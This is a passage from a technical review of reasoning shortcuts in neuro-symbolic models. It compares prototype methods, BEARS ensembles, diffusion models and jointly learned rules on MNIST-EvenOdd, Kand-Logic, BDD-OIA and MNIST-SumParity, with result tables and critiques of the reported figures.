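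Model selection is an unlikely cause, since both studies selected models by label F1. Gödel logic may have slowed LTN down, although the 2024 search also included the product and selected Gödel. An experimenter could separate the remaining possible causes by running DPL with each network, with and without the entropy term, and running LTN in the same four settings with each version of "and". With ten seeds for each of the 12 settings, this would take 120 runs.

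## Getting the most from a few concept labels

Annotating every 4 and 9 in the MNIST-EvenOdd training set means labelling about 3,360 digit images, if the eight sums are equally common. Prototype methods need far fewer labels because they compare new images with a handful of labelled ones. Uncertainty-aware methods start with no concept labels and show which concepts the task does not determine, so an annotator can label those first.

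In theory, two labels are enough for MNIST-EvenOdd if one is for an even digit and the other for an odd digit. A label for a second even digit would not rule out any more readings. More generally, Takemura and colleagues suggest asking for the label on which the remaining readings differ.

### Anchoring concepts to labelled examples

In the prototype method of *Right for the Right Reasons*, a network $f$ turns each image into a list of numbers, its embedding. The prototype of a concept value $c$ is the average embedding of its labelled examples $S_c$:

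$$m_c = \frac{1}{|S_c|}\sum_{x \in S_c} f(x).$$

The model then classifies a new image by its distance to the prototypes:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-\lVert f(x) - m_c\rVert^2)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(-\lVert f(x) - m_{c'}\rVert^2)}.$$

For example, if the squared distances to the prototypes of 4, 9 and 7 are 1, 2 and 4, and all other prototypes are far away, the probabilities are 71%, 26% and 4%. DPL, SL or LTN then uses these probabilities as usual. Training applies the rule loss to images without concept labels and also teaches the model to classify the labelled examples.

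The paper proves that the rule loss $L$ changes an embedding $z$ according to the gradient

$$\nabla_z L = 2\sum_c \frac{\partial L}{\partial p_c}\, p_c \Big(m_c - \sum_{c'} p_{c'} m_{c'}\Big).$$

The factor $p_c$ is tiny for distant prototypes. The rules can therefore determine whether an image is classified as a 4 or a 9 if it lies near both prototypes, but they hardly make it more likely to be classified as a 0 if that prototype is far away.

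Expanding the square shows that the distance formula is an ordinary softmax layer with weights $2m_c$ and biases $-\lVert m_c\rVert^2$. Any softmax layer has a gradient of this form, although the paper says standard networks lack this property. Prototypes differ in where the weights come from. In an ordinary network, the weights for "6" are free parameters, so training can turn them towards images of 4s. With prototypes, those weights are determined by where the network places the labelled 6. To read 4s as 6s, the network would have to move most 4s towards the labelled 6 without moving the labelled 4 with them, which is difficult if it treats similar images similarly.

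### Results with one example per concept

The tests on MNIST-EvenOdd and Kand-Logic used ten seeds. On MNIST-EvenOdd, the researchers labelled one random image per digit, ten in all. On Kand-Logic, they labelled nine objects, one for each combination of shape and colour, so each colour and each shape had three examples.

The main competing method used the same labelled examples plus altered copies of them (over 200 per digit, made by shifting, rotating and distorting the images). It trained its concept extractor on these first and then learned from the task labels. The table gives the concept F1.

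| Task | Framework | No concept labels | Pretrained on the same examples | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | DPL | 4 ± 5 | 55 ± 28 | 96 ± 4 |
| | SL | 4 ± 4 | 42 ± 28 | 98 ± 1 |
| | LTN | 5 ± 4 | 39 ± 25 | 95 ± 3 |
| | CCN+ | 1 ± 3 | 22 ± 10 | 95 ± 5 |
| Kand-Logic | DPL | 25 ± 6 | 91 ± 4 | 94 ± 0 |
| | SL | 20 ± 4 | 90 ± 1 | 92 ± 2 |
| | LTN | 22 ± 6 | 90 ± 1 | 90 ± 1 |

(CCN+ is a framework that builds the rules into the network's output layer.)

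The prototypes' advantage is large on MNIST-EvenOdd and almost absent on Kand-Logic. The paper attributes the difference to Kand-Logic's uniform computer-drawn shapes, but differences between the networks may also contribute. On Kand-Logic, the researchers gave the competitor separate extractors for shape and colour to match the prototype model. This change alone raised pretrained DPL from 58 to 91, about ten times the gain that prototypes then added. On MNIST-EvenOdd, the prototype model used a deeper convolutional network than its competitors, which may explain part of its lead. Running the pretrained models on that network would separate its effect from that of the prototypes.

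After pretraining, the extractor can also forget the labelled digits once training on the sums begins. The paper therefore includes a version that trains on the labelled examples again before every epoch. It scored 81 ± 33 with DPL, 94 ± 12 with SL and 19 ± 26 with LTN. Eight runs at 98 and two at 13 would give nearly the DPL figures, so the method probably works in most DPL runs, and prototypes mainly make success more reliable. For LTN, the gap between the two methods is far too large for that explanation.

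In the comparison with the entropy term (H), reconstruction (R) and concept supervision (C), the competitors had more labels, since C covers every 4 and 9. They were probably tuned less, since the appendix lists one set of hyperparameters per framework. The weight of C matters a great deal on this task.

The number of labels used to form and test the prototypes is also not entirely clear. When no altered copies were used, each training episode used one example to form a prototype and another to test it, which requires two labelled images per digit unless the same image served both purposes.

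On Kand-Logic, DPL with prototypes had a label F1 of 99, compared with 80 for the pretrained version. A label F1 of 99 is surprisingly high for a concept accuracy of 94%. With nine objects per example and independent errors, 43% of the examples would contain at least one misread object. A possible explanation is that the object detector sometimes listed an image's objects in a different order from the annotations. That would lower the concept score without affecting the label, because the rule ignores order.

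### Driving scenes are still unsolved

The BDD-OIA experiment used all 21 concept annotations for each of 126 frames, or 2,646 yes/no labels. With prototypes, DPL's concept F1 rose from 8 ± 13 to 16 ± 15, while pretraining on the same frames gave 5 ± 13. If these are spreads over ten seeds, the gain from prototypes is only 1.3 standard errors. But the spreads are so similar across methods that they may instead reflect differences between the 21 concepts.

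Even 16 is a poor score, because a model that reported all 21 concepts in every frame would score about 20, given the concept frequencies listed in the paper. Concept collapse improved more clearly, falling from 0.82 to 0.35, so the model at least stopped giving nearly the same answer for every scene. The prototypes also reduced label accuracy on this task, as the earlier comparison showed.

### Do concepts form separate clusters?

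The paper proves that one label per concept can rule out as many shortcuts as labelling every occurrence of each concept. The proof assumes that the embeddings form separate clusters, so that all images of a concept lie closest to the same prototype and no two concepts share a prototype. This is a strong assumption, because if it held and every digit had one correctly labelled image, finding the nearest prototype would classify every image correctly without any rules.

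Leaving some concepts without examples tests the assumption. When a concept has no examples, the model places its prototype at a random point near the average of the known ones. If colours formed separate clusters, labels for two colours would be enough to identify the third by elimination, and the score wouldn't change. The table shows the concept F1 on Kand-Logic over five runs, each leaving out a random selection of the six colours and shapes.

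| Values without examples | DPL | SL | LTN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94 ± 0 | 92 ± 2 | 90 ± 1 |
| 1 | 65 ± 3 | 73 ± 3 | 64 ± 2 |
| 2 | 42 ± 2 | 55 ± 4 | 41 ± 2 |

The scores fall steeply, so elimination doesn't work. A new cluster apparently doesn't form around a prototype that has no example. That prototype's position also matters. In tests with SL on MNIST-EvenOdd, the concepts got worse when the researchers drew the random points from a distribution about 30% wider. Labeling one example of every concept value is therefore a better use of labels than labeling many examples of a few values.

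When the labels cover every concept value, the rules help form the clusters. The prototype models' concept scores on MNIST-EvenOdd improved as the researchers added more digit pairs labelled only with their sums. The scores of the pretrained models with extra concept supervision varied widely from one amount of data to the next.

*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* criticizes prototype methods for needing a handwritten rule loss for each task. This is a real drawback, but DPL, SL and LTN need the rules with or without prototypes.

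### Why independent concepts cannot express doubt

When there are too few labels to determine every concept, a model can still be useful if it is uncertain about the concepts the labels leave ambiguous. Most neuro-symbolic models can't express this uncertainty because they predict each concept independently given the input. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* that common training losses push such models towards overconfidence.

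For example, in an XOR task with two digit images, each image is a 0 or a 1, and the label records whether they differ. Reading every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 still gives the correct labels, so when shown a 0 and a 1, a model that reflects this ambiguity would give (0,1) and (1,0) a probability of one half each.

Let $a$ and $b$ be the probabilities that the first and the second image show a 1. With independent predictions, the probability of "different" is

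$$a(1-b) + (1-a)b.$$

A model that is equally unsure whether each digit is 0 or 1 has $a = b = 1/2$, which makes this probability one half. It also gives (0,0) and (1,1) a quarter each, so it can no longer predict the label. The formula equals 1 only if one image is certainly a 0 and the other certainly a 1. A model that predicts the labels perfectly must therefore be certain of one assignment of digits, with no way to tell whether it is the right one.

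van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, trained such a model 20 times. Every run learned the labels, and 11 learned the swapped digits, much like a coin toss. They then trained a network with one output for each of the four digit pairs, using a loss that rewards an even spread over all the pairs compatible with the label. This network also learned the labels, and it gave each valid pair a probability of about one half.

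The flexible network and the new loss are both necessary. A flexible network with the ordinary loss still tends to put nearly all its probability on one answer. An independent model with the new loss learns nothing, because $a = b = 1/2$ minimizes that loss for both labels.

Faronius and Dos Martires argued in 2025 that the earlier criticism of independence didn't apply to typical tasks. van Krieken and colleagues reply that the problem used in that argument has no shortcuts, so there was nothing to be uncertain about. They also acknowledge that a DeepProbLog program can represent dependent concepts with extra helper variables, though the standard benchmark programs don't include any. Independence is harmless in some ambiguous cases, such as the earlier example where a red light is certain and only the pedestrian is in doubt.

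### BEARS, an ensemble trained to disagree

In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) average the predictions of several extractors. For XOR, two extractors are enough, one with the intended reading and one with the swap. Each is certain and predicts every label correctly, but their average gives (0,1) and (1,0) probability one half each. When the rules and data determine a concept, every extractor gives it the same reading, so the average stays confident about it.

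Ordinary ensembles rely on random seeds to produce different members. BEARS trains its members one after another and rewards each new member for disagreeing with the others. Member $t$ maximises

$$\log p_t(y \mid x; K) + \gamma_1\, \mathrm{KL}\Big(p_t(C \mid x)\,\Big\|\,\frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} p_j(C \mid x)\Big) + \gamma_2\, H[p_t(C \mid x)].$$

The middle term measures how far the new member's concept predictions are from the ensemble's average. It is 0 if all members agree and $\log t$ if the new member's predictions don't overlap with those of earlier members. The last term rewards uncertainty within a member, and Marconato and colleagues switched it off for the MNIST tasks. Members settle on the same shortcut if the weights are too small and stop fitting the labels if the weights are too large.

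The experiments measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that is 90% confident about a group of digits and gets 60% of them right has a calibration error of 30 percentage points on that group.

On MNIST-Half, BEARS with five members roughly halved the concept calibration error. Averaged over five seeds, DPL's error fell from 69 to 37, SL's from 71 to 38 and LTN's from 70 to 36. An ordinary five-member ensemble reduced DPL's error only to 64, evidently because different seeds produced much the same shortcut.

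BEARS did not remove the shortcut. Concept accuracy stayed at 43% in all three frameworks, which matches the share of 0s and 1s in the seven ordered training pairs (six of 14 digits, or 42.9%). The models therefore read every 0 and 1 correctly and every 2, 3 and 4 wrongly, with or without BEARS. The ensemble only lowers confidence in the wrong readings, so a user can tell not to rely on them.

According to the main text, BEARS was uncertain about every digit except the 0. But the training sums also determine the 1, as the paper's appendix says, so the uncertainty about the 1 was unwarranted.

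On BDD-OIA, BEARS with 20 members reduced DPL's calibration error over all concepts together from 84 to 58. Concept F1 rose from 34 to 42, and label F1 fell from 72 to 70. This experiment used the entropy term, so disagreement between members may not explain the whole improvement.

Training takes longer because there are more networks. On MNIST-Half, the fifth member took 0.073 seconds per batch, compared with 0.011 for plain DPL. Training all five members therefore takes at most about 33 times as long as training one plain model, and probably less, because earlier members are compared with fewer others.

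### Filling in concepts step by step

An ensemble can represent only as many readings as it has members. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) avoids this limit with a single network that fills in the concepts gradually. The network starts with all concepts hidden, reveals some, and predicts the rest from the image and the values already revealed. In the XOR example, it can choose 0 or 1 for the first image with equal probability and then choose the opposite for the second. Each step uses independent predictions, but the finished pairs are dependent, so every sample gives the correct label.

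True concepts aren't available for training, so the model first samples concepts that fit the label. It hides some of them and learns to restore them, while a second loss term penalizes predictions that don't lead to the right label. A third term encourages variety in the sampled concepts. The plain version of this term spreads the predictions over all concept values, while the label-aware version spreads them only over combinations that give the correct label, which requires a representation of the rules that allows exact calculation.

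The table compares the models over ten seeds, without any concept labels. All figures are percentages, and lower calibration errors are better.

| Task | Concept measure | DPL | BEARS with DPL | Diffusion, plain | Diffusion, label-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half | Accuracy | 42.8 ± 0.1 | 43.3 ± 0.8 | 79.4 ± 6.6 | 71.2 ± 1.8 |
| | Accuracy, withheld pairs | 39.0 ± 0.1 | 39.5 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 0.5 | 61.8 ± 0.9 |
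| | Calibration error | 69.4 ± 0.4 | 36.8 ± 0.2 | 37.9 ± 5.0 | 4.6 ± 2.7 |
| | Calibration error, withheld pairs | 86.7 ± 0.2 | 37.9 ± 2.2 | 32.8 ± 2.6 | 11.2 ± 1.4 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Accuracy | 0.4 ± 0.0 | 0.5 ± 0.1 | 0.4 ± 0.3 | 20.3 ± 1.3 |
| | Accuracy, withheld pairs | 7.5 ± 0.3 | 9.4 ± 2.1 | 4.7 ± 0.5 | 14.3 ± 0.8 |
| | Calibration error | 81.0 ± 1.2 | 28.8 ± 2.2 | 20.9 ± 0.5 | 2.6 ± 1.2 |
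| | Calibration error, withheld pairs | 85.4 ± 0.7 | 26.8 ± 1.6 | 19.1 ± 0.5 | 11.2 ± 1.4 |

The label-aware model has the same calibration error on withheld pairs for both tasks (11.17 ± 1.35), so one of the two figures is probably a copying error. A model that is certain of everything and right 43% of the time should have a calibration error of 57, but DPL's is 69. Something else must have raised it, such as low confidence in the correct digits or a different way of calculating the error, so only comparisons within a row are safe.

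The label-aware model is much better calibrated than BEARS and also more accurate. On MNIST-EvenOdd, though, the higher accuracy is mostly a by-product of the model's uncertainty between possible readings of each digit. If one network reads every digit, each digit has six readings that fit the training sums. A model that gave all six equal probability and picked one at random would be right 17% of the time, close to the measured 20%. Plain DPL does worse because it assigns high probability to readings that are wrong for every digit.

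On MNIST-Half, three readings fit the sums equally well, so the same kind of guessing would give 62%. Both diffusion models score higher than that on familiar pairs, so something in their training other than the labels favours the intended reading. On another task, it might favour a wrong one.

Van Krieken and colleagues tested only the plain version of the diffusion model on BDD-OIA, where it had a concept F1 of 18.5 and a calibration error of 18.9. BEARS did about as well, with 19.3 and 16.0, and plain DPL did worse, with 10.4 and 38.9. The F1 scores of the diffusion model and BEARS are again close to the 20 that a model could get by reporting every concept in every frame.

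*Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* adds a description of how the concepts relate to one another, which training uses as a soft preference among concept combinations. The only labels it needs are still task labels.

### Letting the model choose what to label

An annotator can use a calibrated model's uncertainty to choose which concepts to label. Marconato and colleagues tested this on a version of Kand-Logic where the task is to decide whether a third image continues the pattern of the first two. They first gave DPL labels for ten red squares, because it couldn't learn the task without them. Then, in each round, they added shape and colour labels for the ten objects with the highest uncertainty.

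With BEARS, concept accuracy exceeded 90% after 50 queries. Choosing queries by plain DPL's uncertainty did no better than choosing them at random, and both levelled off at about 75%. Plain DPL is confident even where it is wrong, so its uncertainty is a poor basis for choosing queries. All three models had high label accuracy regardless of their concept accuracy.

Better label choices may not explain the whole gap. If the nine combinations of shape and colour are equally common, 50 random picks cover all of them about 97% of the time. The random strategy therefore had examples of nearly every combination, but still reached only 75%. BEARS also averages five networks, which could make better use of the same labels. A BEARS ensemble with randomly chosen labels would show how much the choice contributes, but the experiment didn't include one.

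The overview of reasoning shortcuts by Marconato and colleagues also describes using uncertainty to guide annotation. The diffusion models would be natural candidates for this because they are better calibrated than BEARS on the MNIST tasks, but their paper suggests this use without testing it.

### What a labelling budget buys

The next table compares the DPL results. Scores are concept F1 unless marked as accuracy, and the two metrics are nearly equal when a model predicts most concepts correctly.

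| Task | Method | Labelled examples | Concept score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | No mitigation | 0 | 4 |
| | Diffusion model, label-aware | 0 | 20 (accuracy) |
| | Pretraining | 10 digits | 55 |
| | Pretraining repeated before each epoch | 10 digits | 81 |
| | Prototypes | 10 digits | 96 |
| | C (every 4 and 9) | about 3,360 digits | 1 |
| | H+C (every 4 and 9) | about 3,360 digits | 96 |
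| Kand-Logic | Pretraining | 9 objects | 91 |
| | Prototypes | 9 objects | 94 |
| Kand-Logic, pattern version | Random choice | 10 red squares + 50 queries | about 75 (accuracy) |
| | Choice by BEARS | 10 red squares + 50 queries | over 90 (accuracy) |
| BDD-OIA | Prototypes | 126 frames | 16 |

On MNIST-EvenOdd, prototypes with ten labelled images do as well as H+C with thousands, partly because the ten images cover all the digits and the thousands cover only two. Training DPL with the entropy term on the same ten images would show whether prototypes are needed. The case for prototypes is stronger for SL, because no combination of the older mitigations raised its concept F1 above 62.

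Labeling nine objects spread across the concept values on Kand-Logic helped as much as labeling about 60 objects in the BEARS experiment, although the tasks and networks differ. When a task has few concept values and an annotator can find an example of each, it makes sense to start by labeling one of each. Using the model's uncertainty to choose which objects to label should matter more when there are too many values to cover.

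BDD-OIA is such a case, but there is little evidence for it, and its scores can't be compared between papers. Plain DPL has a concept F1 of 8 in the prototype study, 10 in the diffusion study, 34 in the BEARS study and 39 in the 2023 study, probably because the papers calculate the score differently. Full concept supervision added 21 points in the 2023 study, while 126 annotated frames with prototypes added 8 in the prototype study. No one has measured how the score grows between 126 frames and the full training set of about 16,000, or whether it would grow faster if BEARS were used to pick the frames.

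## When the rules are learned as well

Apart from a few baselines, the models compared so far had the correct rules from the start. If nobody has written the rules down, a model has to learn them from the labels along with the concepts. Training then chooses a pair: the map $\alpha$ from true to predicted concepts, and a function $\beta$ from predicted concepts to labels. If $\beta^*$ stands for the true rules, fitting the labels requires only

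$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta^*(g) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in the training distribution.}$$

A joint reasoning shortcut is a pair that meets this condition with the wrong concepts, the wrong rules or both. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti et al., 2025) reports the main experiments on these shortcuts.

### Odd or even

Their running example, MNIST-SumParity, asks whether the sum of two digits is odd. In a biased version, the training data contain every (even, even), (odd, odd) and (odd, even) pair, but never an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can fit these data in several unintended ways:

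| What the model learns | Concepts | Rule | Withheld (even, odd) pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, then checks whether the sum is odd | wrong | right | correct |
| Reads every digit correctly, but answers "odd" only if the first digit is odd and the second even | right | wrong | wrong |
| Reads even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, then subtracts the second from the first | wrong | wrong | wrong |

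Subtraction gives 1 − 0 = 1 for an odd digit followed by an even one, which is correct. For the withheld pairs it gives 0 − 1 = −1, which is not a valid label.

If the correct rule were built in, leaving out these pairs would not cause labeling errors. If the network reads each digit separately, the training pairs force it to read all even digits as numbers of one parity and all odd digits as numbers of the other, so the withheld sums still come out odd. Failures on the withheld pairs therefore come from the learned rule.

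### Harmless renamings

Swapping 4 and 9 is an error when the rules are given, but a model that also learns the rules can make the same swap in them, so the names of its concepts are arbitrary. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore accept any solution that differs from the intended one only by a one-to-one renaming of concept values, a reordering of the concepts, or both, provided that the learned rules undo the change. For two digits and one shared reader that keeps their order, 10! = 3,628,800 solutions are acceptable.

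One of their models, trained on ordinary MNIST-Addition, labels images of 4 as 0 and images of 3 as 1. Its learned rule table gives 8 for two 0s and 7 for a 0 and a 1. When the labels are replaced with the digits they stand for, the table is ordinary addition.

The scoring does this translation automatically. It measures how strongly each predicted value correlates with each true value on the test data, then uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation. Concept F1 compares the renamed predictions with the true concepts. For rule F1, the experimenters translate the *true* concepts into the model's names, feed them into the learned rules and compare the output with the correct labels.

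These concept scores are not comparable with those from fixed rules. The full swap on MNIST-EvenOdd has a concept F1 of 0 under the usual scoring but would get 100 after renaming the concepts. Renaming cannot fix a merger, because it cannot separate two digits that share a value.

### How many joint shortcuts are there?

MNIST-Addition has no reasoning shortcuts when the data are complete and the extractor reads each digit separately. If the extractor gave 4 and 9 the same name, the rules would receive the same input for 4 + 1 and 9 + 1 and would have to output both 5 and 10, which is impossible. The extractor must therefore give all ten digits different names, and the labels then determine the whole rule table.

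MNIST-SumParity is far more permissive, because the extractor only has to avoid giving an even and an odd digit the same name. Bortolotti and colleagues counted its shortcuts for smaller sets of digits:

| Digit values | Shortcuts with the rule given | Joint shortcuts | Joint shortcuts, ignoring unused table entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 63 | about 110,000 | about 127 |
| 6 | about 3,000 | about 4 × 10¹¹ | about 17,000 |
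| 8 | about 260,000 | about 5 × 10²⁰ | about 4.2 million |

The numbers in the third column are misleadingly large, because nearly all of these solutions differ only in the rule's result for values that the extractor never outputs. The last column is a better guide, and the gap there is a factor of two for four digits and 16 for eight.

Even the last column counts renamed copies of the same shortcut separately. With all ten digits and complete data, there are 52 ways to group the five even digits and 52 ways to group the five odd ones, so 2,704 groupings fit the labels, and only one of them keeps all ten digits apart.

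### What the models learned

The experiments included DPL with the true rules as a reference and five kinds of model that learn them:

- a concept bottleneck model (CBM), here without concept labels and with a separate weight for each pair of digit values in its rule layer
- Deep Symbolic Learning (DSL), which learns a truth table with fuzzy logic
- a version of DSL with probabilistic logic, called DPL* in the paper
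- BEARS*, an ensemble of extractors that share one learned table
- a self-explaining neural network (SENN), whose rule weights change from input to input and which includes a reconstruction loss

The table gives means and standard deviations over five seeds.

| Task | Model | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Collapse | Rule F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Addition | DPL, rules given | 98 ± 1 | 99 ± 1 | 0.01 | – |
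| | CBM | 98 ± 1 | 99 ± 1 | 0.01 | 100 ± 1 |
| | CBM without entropy term | 98 ± 1 | 74 ± 13 | 0.08 | 37 ± 9 |
| | DSL | 96 ± 2 | 98 ± 1 | 0.01 | 100 ± 1 |
| | DPL* | 91 ± 9 | 92 ± 8 | 0.01 | 90 ± 8 |
| | BEARS* | 76 ± 15 | 87 ± 13 | 0.01 | 67 ± 14 |
| | SENN | 97 ± 1 | 80 ± 7 | 0.01 | 75 ± 8 |
| MNIST-SumParity | DPL, rules given | 99 ± 1 | 43 ± 8 | 0.36 | – |
| | CBM | 90 ± 18 | 9 ± 3 | 0.66 | 54 ± 4 |
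| | DSL | 94 ± 3 | 7 ± 1 | 0.80 | 52 ± 1 |
| | DPL* | 99 ± 1 | 7 ± 1 | 0.80 | 50 ± 5 |
| | BEARS* | 99 ± 1 | 30 ± 3 | 0.22 | 36 ± 9 |
| | SENN | 99 ± 1 | 49 ± 5 | 0.01 | 53 ± 6 |
| CLEVR scenes | DPL, rules given | 99 ± 1 | 25 ± 5 | 0.57 | – |
| | CBM | 99 ± 1 | 19 ± 6 | 0.35 | 1 ± 2 |
| | DPL* | 99 ± 1 | 22 ± 4 | 0.57 | 1 ± 1 |
| BDD-OIA | DPL, rules given | 69 ± 3 | 44 ± 1 | 0.88 | – |
| | CBM | 62 ± 3 | 43 ± 2 | 0.06 | 42 ± 3 |

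On MNIST-Addition, most models learned good concepts and rules from labels alone, as expected for a task without joint shortcuts. No model did so on the other tasks.

DSL and DPL* evidently found the simplest of the 2,704 groupings on MNIST-SumParity. Their collapse of 0.80 means that they used only two of the ten values. If one value stands for all even digits and the other for all odd digits, renaming can match each value to only one digit, which gives a concept F1 of 7, the same as the measured score. Training then uses only four of the 100 entries in the rule table. The rule F1 of about 50 mostly reflects the other 96 entries, which are close to random.

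Whether such a model has failed depends on its purpose. It has learned to tell odd from even and to combine the two correctly, which solves the task as long as the training data are complete, but it is useless to anyone who wants to reuse the digits.

The rule F1 of 1 on the CLEVR scenes also needs careful interpretation. These scenes contain computer-rendered objects and fall into three classes defined by rules such as "a large cube and a large cylinder". The experimenters scored the learned rules on 100 random combinations of concept values, and the training images probably contained few of these combinations.

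### Correct concepts with incorrect rules

To find out how much supervision helps, Bortolotti and colleagues trained the CBM on the biased version of MNIST-SumParity. They added labels for all the concepts, labels for the rules (true digits fed directly into the rule layer and paired with the correct answer), or both.

| Supervision | Label F1, training combinations | Label F1, withheld pairs | Rule F1, training combinations | Rule F1, withheld pairs |
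|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 ± 1 | 1 ± 1 | 55 ± 5 | 47 ± 7 |
| Rules | 99 ± 1 | 1 ± 1 | 56 ± 6 | 58 ± 8 |
| Concepts | 97 ± 1 | 40 ± 14 | 88 ± 4 | 31 ± 12 |
| Both | 97 ± 1 | 97 ± 2 | 95 ± 1 | 69 ± 27 |

Without supervision, the CBM labels almost every withheld sum "even". A model that had learned the subtraction shortcut would do the same if it could only answer "odd" or "even".

Full concept labels raise the score on the withheld pairs only to 40. The model recognizes the digits, but its training data never pairs an even first digit with an odd second one. This leaves 25 of the 100 entries in its rule table undetermined, with $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) ways to fill them in. Good concepts therefore do not guarantee correct rules. The same problem arises wherever two concepts nearly always occur together, since the rules can then use either one.

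With rule supervision alone, the model scores only 1 on the withheld pairs. This is puzzling because a model that had a fully correct table and read the digits separately would have to get those pairs right. Either the supervision did not reach the table entries for those pairs or the network did not read the digits separately.

The rule scores are also unreliable when digits have merged, because much of the renaming is arbitrary. After a random renaming, a perfect parity table would agree with the correct labels on only 56% of digit pairs, close to the reported scores of 56 and 58. With both kinds of supervision, a label F1 of 97 on the withheld pairs is hard to reconcile with a rule F1 of 69. The label score is safer to rely on because it needs no renaming.

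### Mitigations that stop helping

The main comparison of mitigations used the CBM on MNIST-SumParity with complete data. Bortolotti and colleagues varied the share of concept labels from 0 to 100%, adding labels for two digits at a time, and separately varied the share of rule labels. They also tested the entropy term, reconstruction and contrastive learning, each alone and all three together. The paper calls this combination H+R+C, where C stands for contrastive learning, not concept supervision. All models read the digits separately, so the experiments do not show what disentanglement contributes.

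Concept labels improved the concepts and the rules and reduced collapse. The entropy term and reconstruction did not improve concept F1 or rule F1 at any level of concept supervision, although they can help under fixed rules when combined with a few concept labels. Contrastive learning consistently reduced collapse but did not improve either F1 score, and neither did the three-way combination. Rule labels made little difference, probably because MNIST-SumParity has many shortcuts even when the rule is correct. On the CLEVR scenes, the researchers tested only contrastive learning and the two kinds of supervision, and the results were similar.

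The evidence against the entropy term and reconstruction is weaker than it looks. The standard CBM already contained a small entropy term, so the comparison lacks a baseline without one. On MNIST-Addition, removing that term lowered concept F1 from 99 to 74 and rule F1 from 100 to 37. Reconstruction had a weight of only 0.01, a tenth of the smallest value in the paper's stated search range. The researchers also kept only the models with the highest label F1 on validation data, but a joint shortcut can score as high on that measure as the intended solution.

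The paper shows how a second task reduces the number of joint shortcuts, but multi-task learning has not been tested in this setting. In their overview of reasoning shortcuts, Marconato and colleagues conclude that concept supervision and multi-task learning help but do not remove all joint shortcuts, and that nobody knows whether stronger remedies exist.

### When removing some shortcuts removes them all

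A model can also blend several readings or rules, so there are infinitely many joint shortcuts to rule out. Bortolotti and colleagues proved that removing the deterministic ones can be enough. In a deterministic shortcut, each combination of true concepts has one reading, and each reading has one label. If no deterministic shortcuts exist, every model that fits the labels perfectly has the intended concepts and rules, up to renaming. The proof assumes that the input determines the concepts and that the concepts determine the label.

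It also needs a condition called extremality. Let $\omega(p)_y$ be the probability that the rule layer gives to label $y$ when it receives the concept distribution $p$. For any two concept vectors $c$ and $c'$ with different predicted labels, and any $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1, the condition requires

$$\max_y \omega(\lambda c + (1-\lambda)c')_y < \max\big(\max_y \omega(c)_y,\; \max_y \omega(c')_y\big).$$

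The condition requires that a model splitting its probability between two readings that imply different labels be less confident than if it put all its probability on one of them. DPL satisfies this because splitting its probability between (3,4) and (3,5) also splits it between the sums 7 and 8, so neither sum can reach 1. A perfect fit needs a probability of 1 for the correct label, which rules out such splits.

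Without the condition, a blend of concept values can act as an extra value. A rule layer might map "half 3, half 5" to its own label, and the extractor could then use that mixture to represent another digit. CBMs do not satisfy the condition for every choice of weights. In a CBM trained to near the optimum on MNIST-Addition, it held for 95% of the relevant pairs of concept vectors, and the largest violation was only 0.0014.

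So the question for each mitigation is whether it removes every deterministic joint shortcut. For MNIST-SumParity with one shared digit reader, the answers are as follows:

| Constraint, if training enforces it perfectly | Shortcuts left with complete data? | Shortcuts left without (even, odd) pairs? |
|---|---|---|
| None | yes | yes |
| Every digit gets its own name | no | yes |
| Correct concept labels for all ten digits | no | yes |
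| Correct rule for all 100 pairs | yes | yes |
| Correct concept labels and correct rule | no | no |

Reconstruction, the entropy term and contrastive learning all aim to make the model assign a different concept to each digit. With complete data this would be enough, so their failure in the experiments means they did not enforce it.

As with fixed rules, uncertain readings can satisfy the entropy term. For example, an extractor can read every even digit as 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 with probability one fifth each, and treat the odd digits the same way. It then uses all ten values equally often and still predicts every label correctly, but it cannot distinguish a 2 from a 4. Extremality does not exclude this mixture, because all the readings lead to the same label. Reconstruction can again fail because of the style code.

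Contrastive learning got the model to use more values. If the model had consistently given each digit one value and had used all ten values, concept F1 would have been close to 100 after renaming. The model must therefore have given some digits several values, perhaps depending on the handwriting, or used some values only in stray errors.

In the biased version, none of these three could be enough even if it worked perfectly, because they constrain the concepts and leave 25 table entries open. A constraint on the rules could determine those entries. For example, if the table had to give the same answer for both orders of a pair, the (odd, even) examples would determine the (even, odd) entries too. Bortolotti and colleagues mention constraining the rule layer as future work.

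### Work since 2025

The 2026 shortcut analyses by Takemura and colleagues and by Xu keep the rules fixed, so they do not update these results. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) includes the odd-or-even task among its datasets but studies conformal sets, which list several possible answers instead of one.

According to Bortolotti and colleagues, Goyal and colleagues proved in 2025 that a CBM variant with a sparsity penalty can recover the intended concepts from labels. The overview by Marconato and colleagues describes a 2025 reinforcement learning method by Dewidar and Umili that learns concepts and task rules from exploration data, then uses shortcut detection to reduce the number of concepts and rules.

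*Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026) learns concepts and rules in separate stages instead of jointly. The first stage learns object properties such as shape and colour with as little as 1% of the concept labels. The program Popper then searches for logical rules that fit a few examples. Because the concepts do not depend on the rule search, the task labels cannot cause a joint shortcut. The rules can still be wrong for combinations missing from the examples, as the CBM's were when it had full concept labels.
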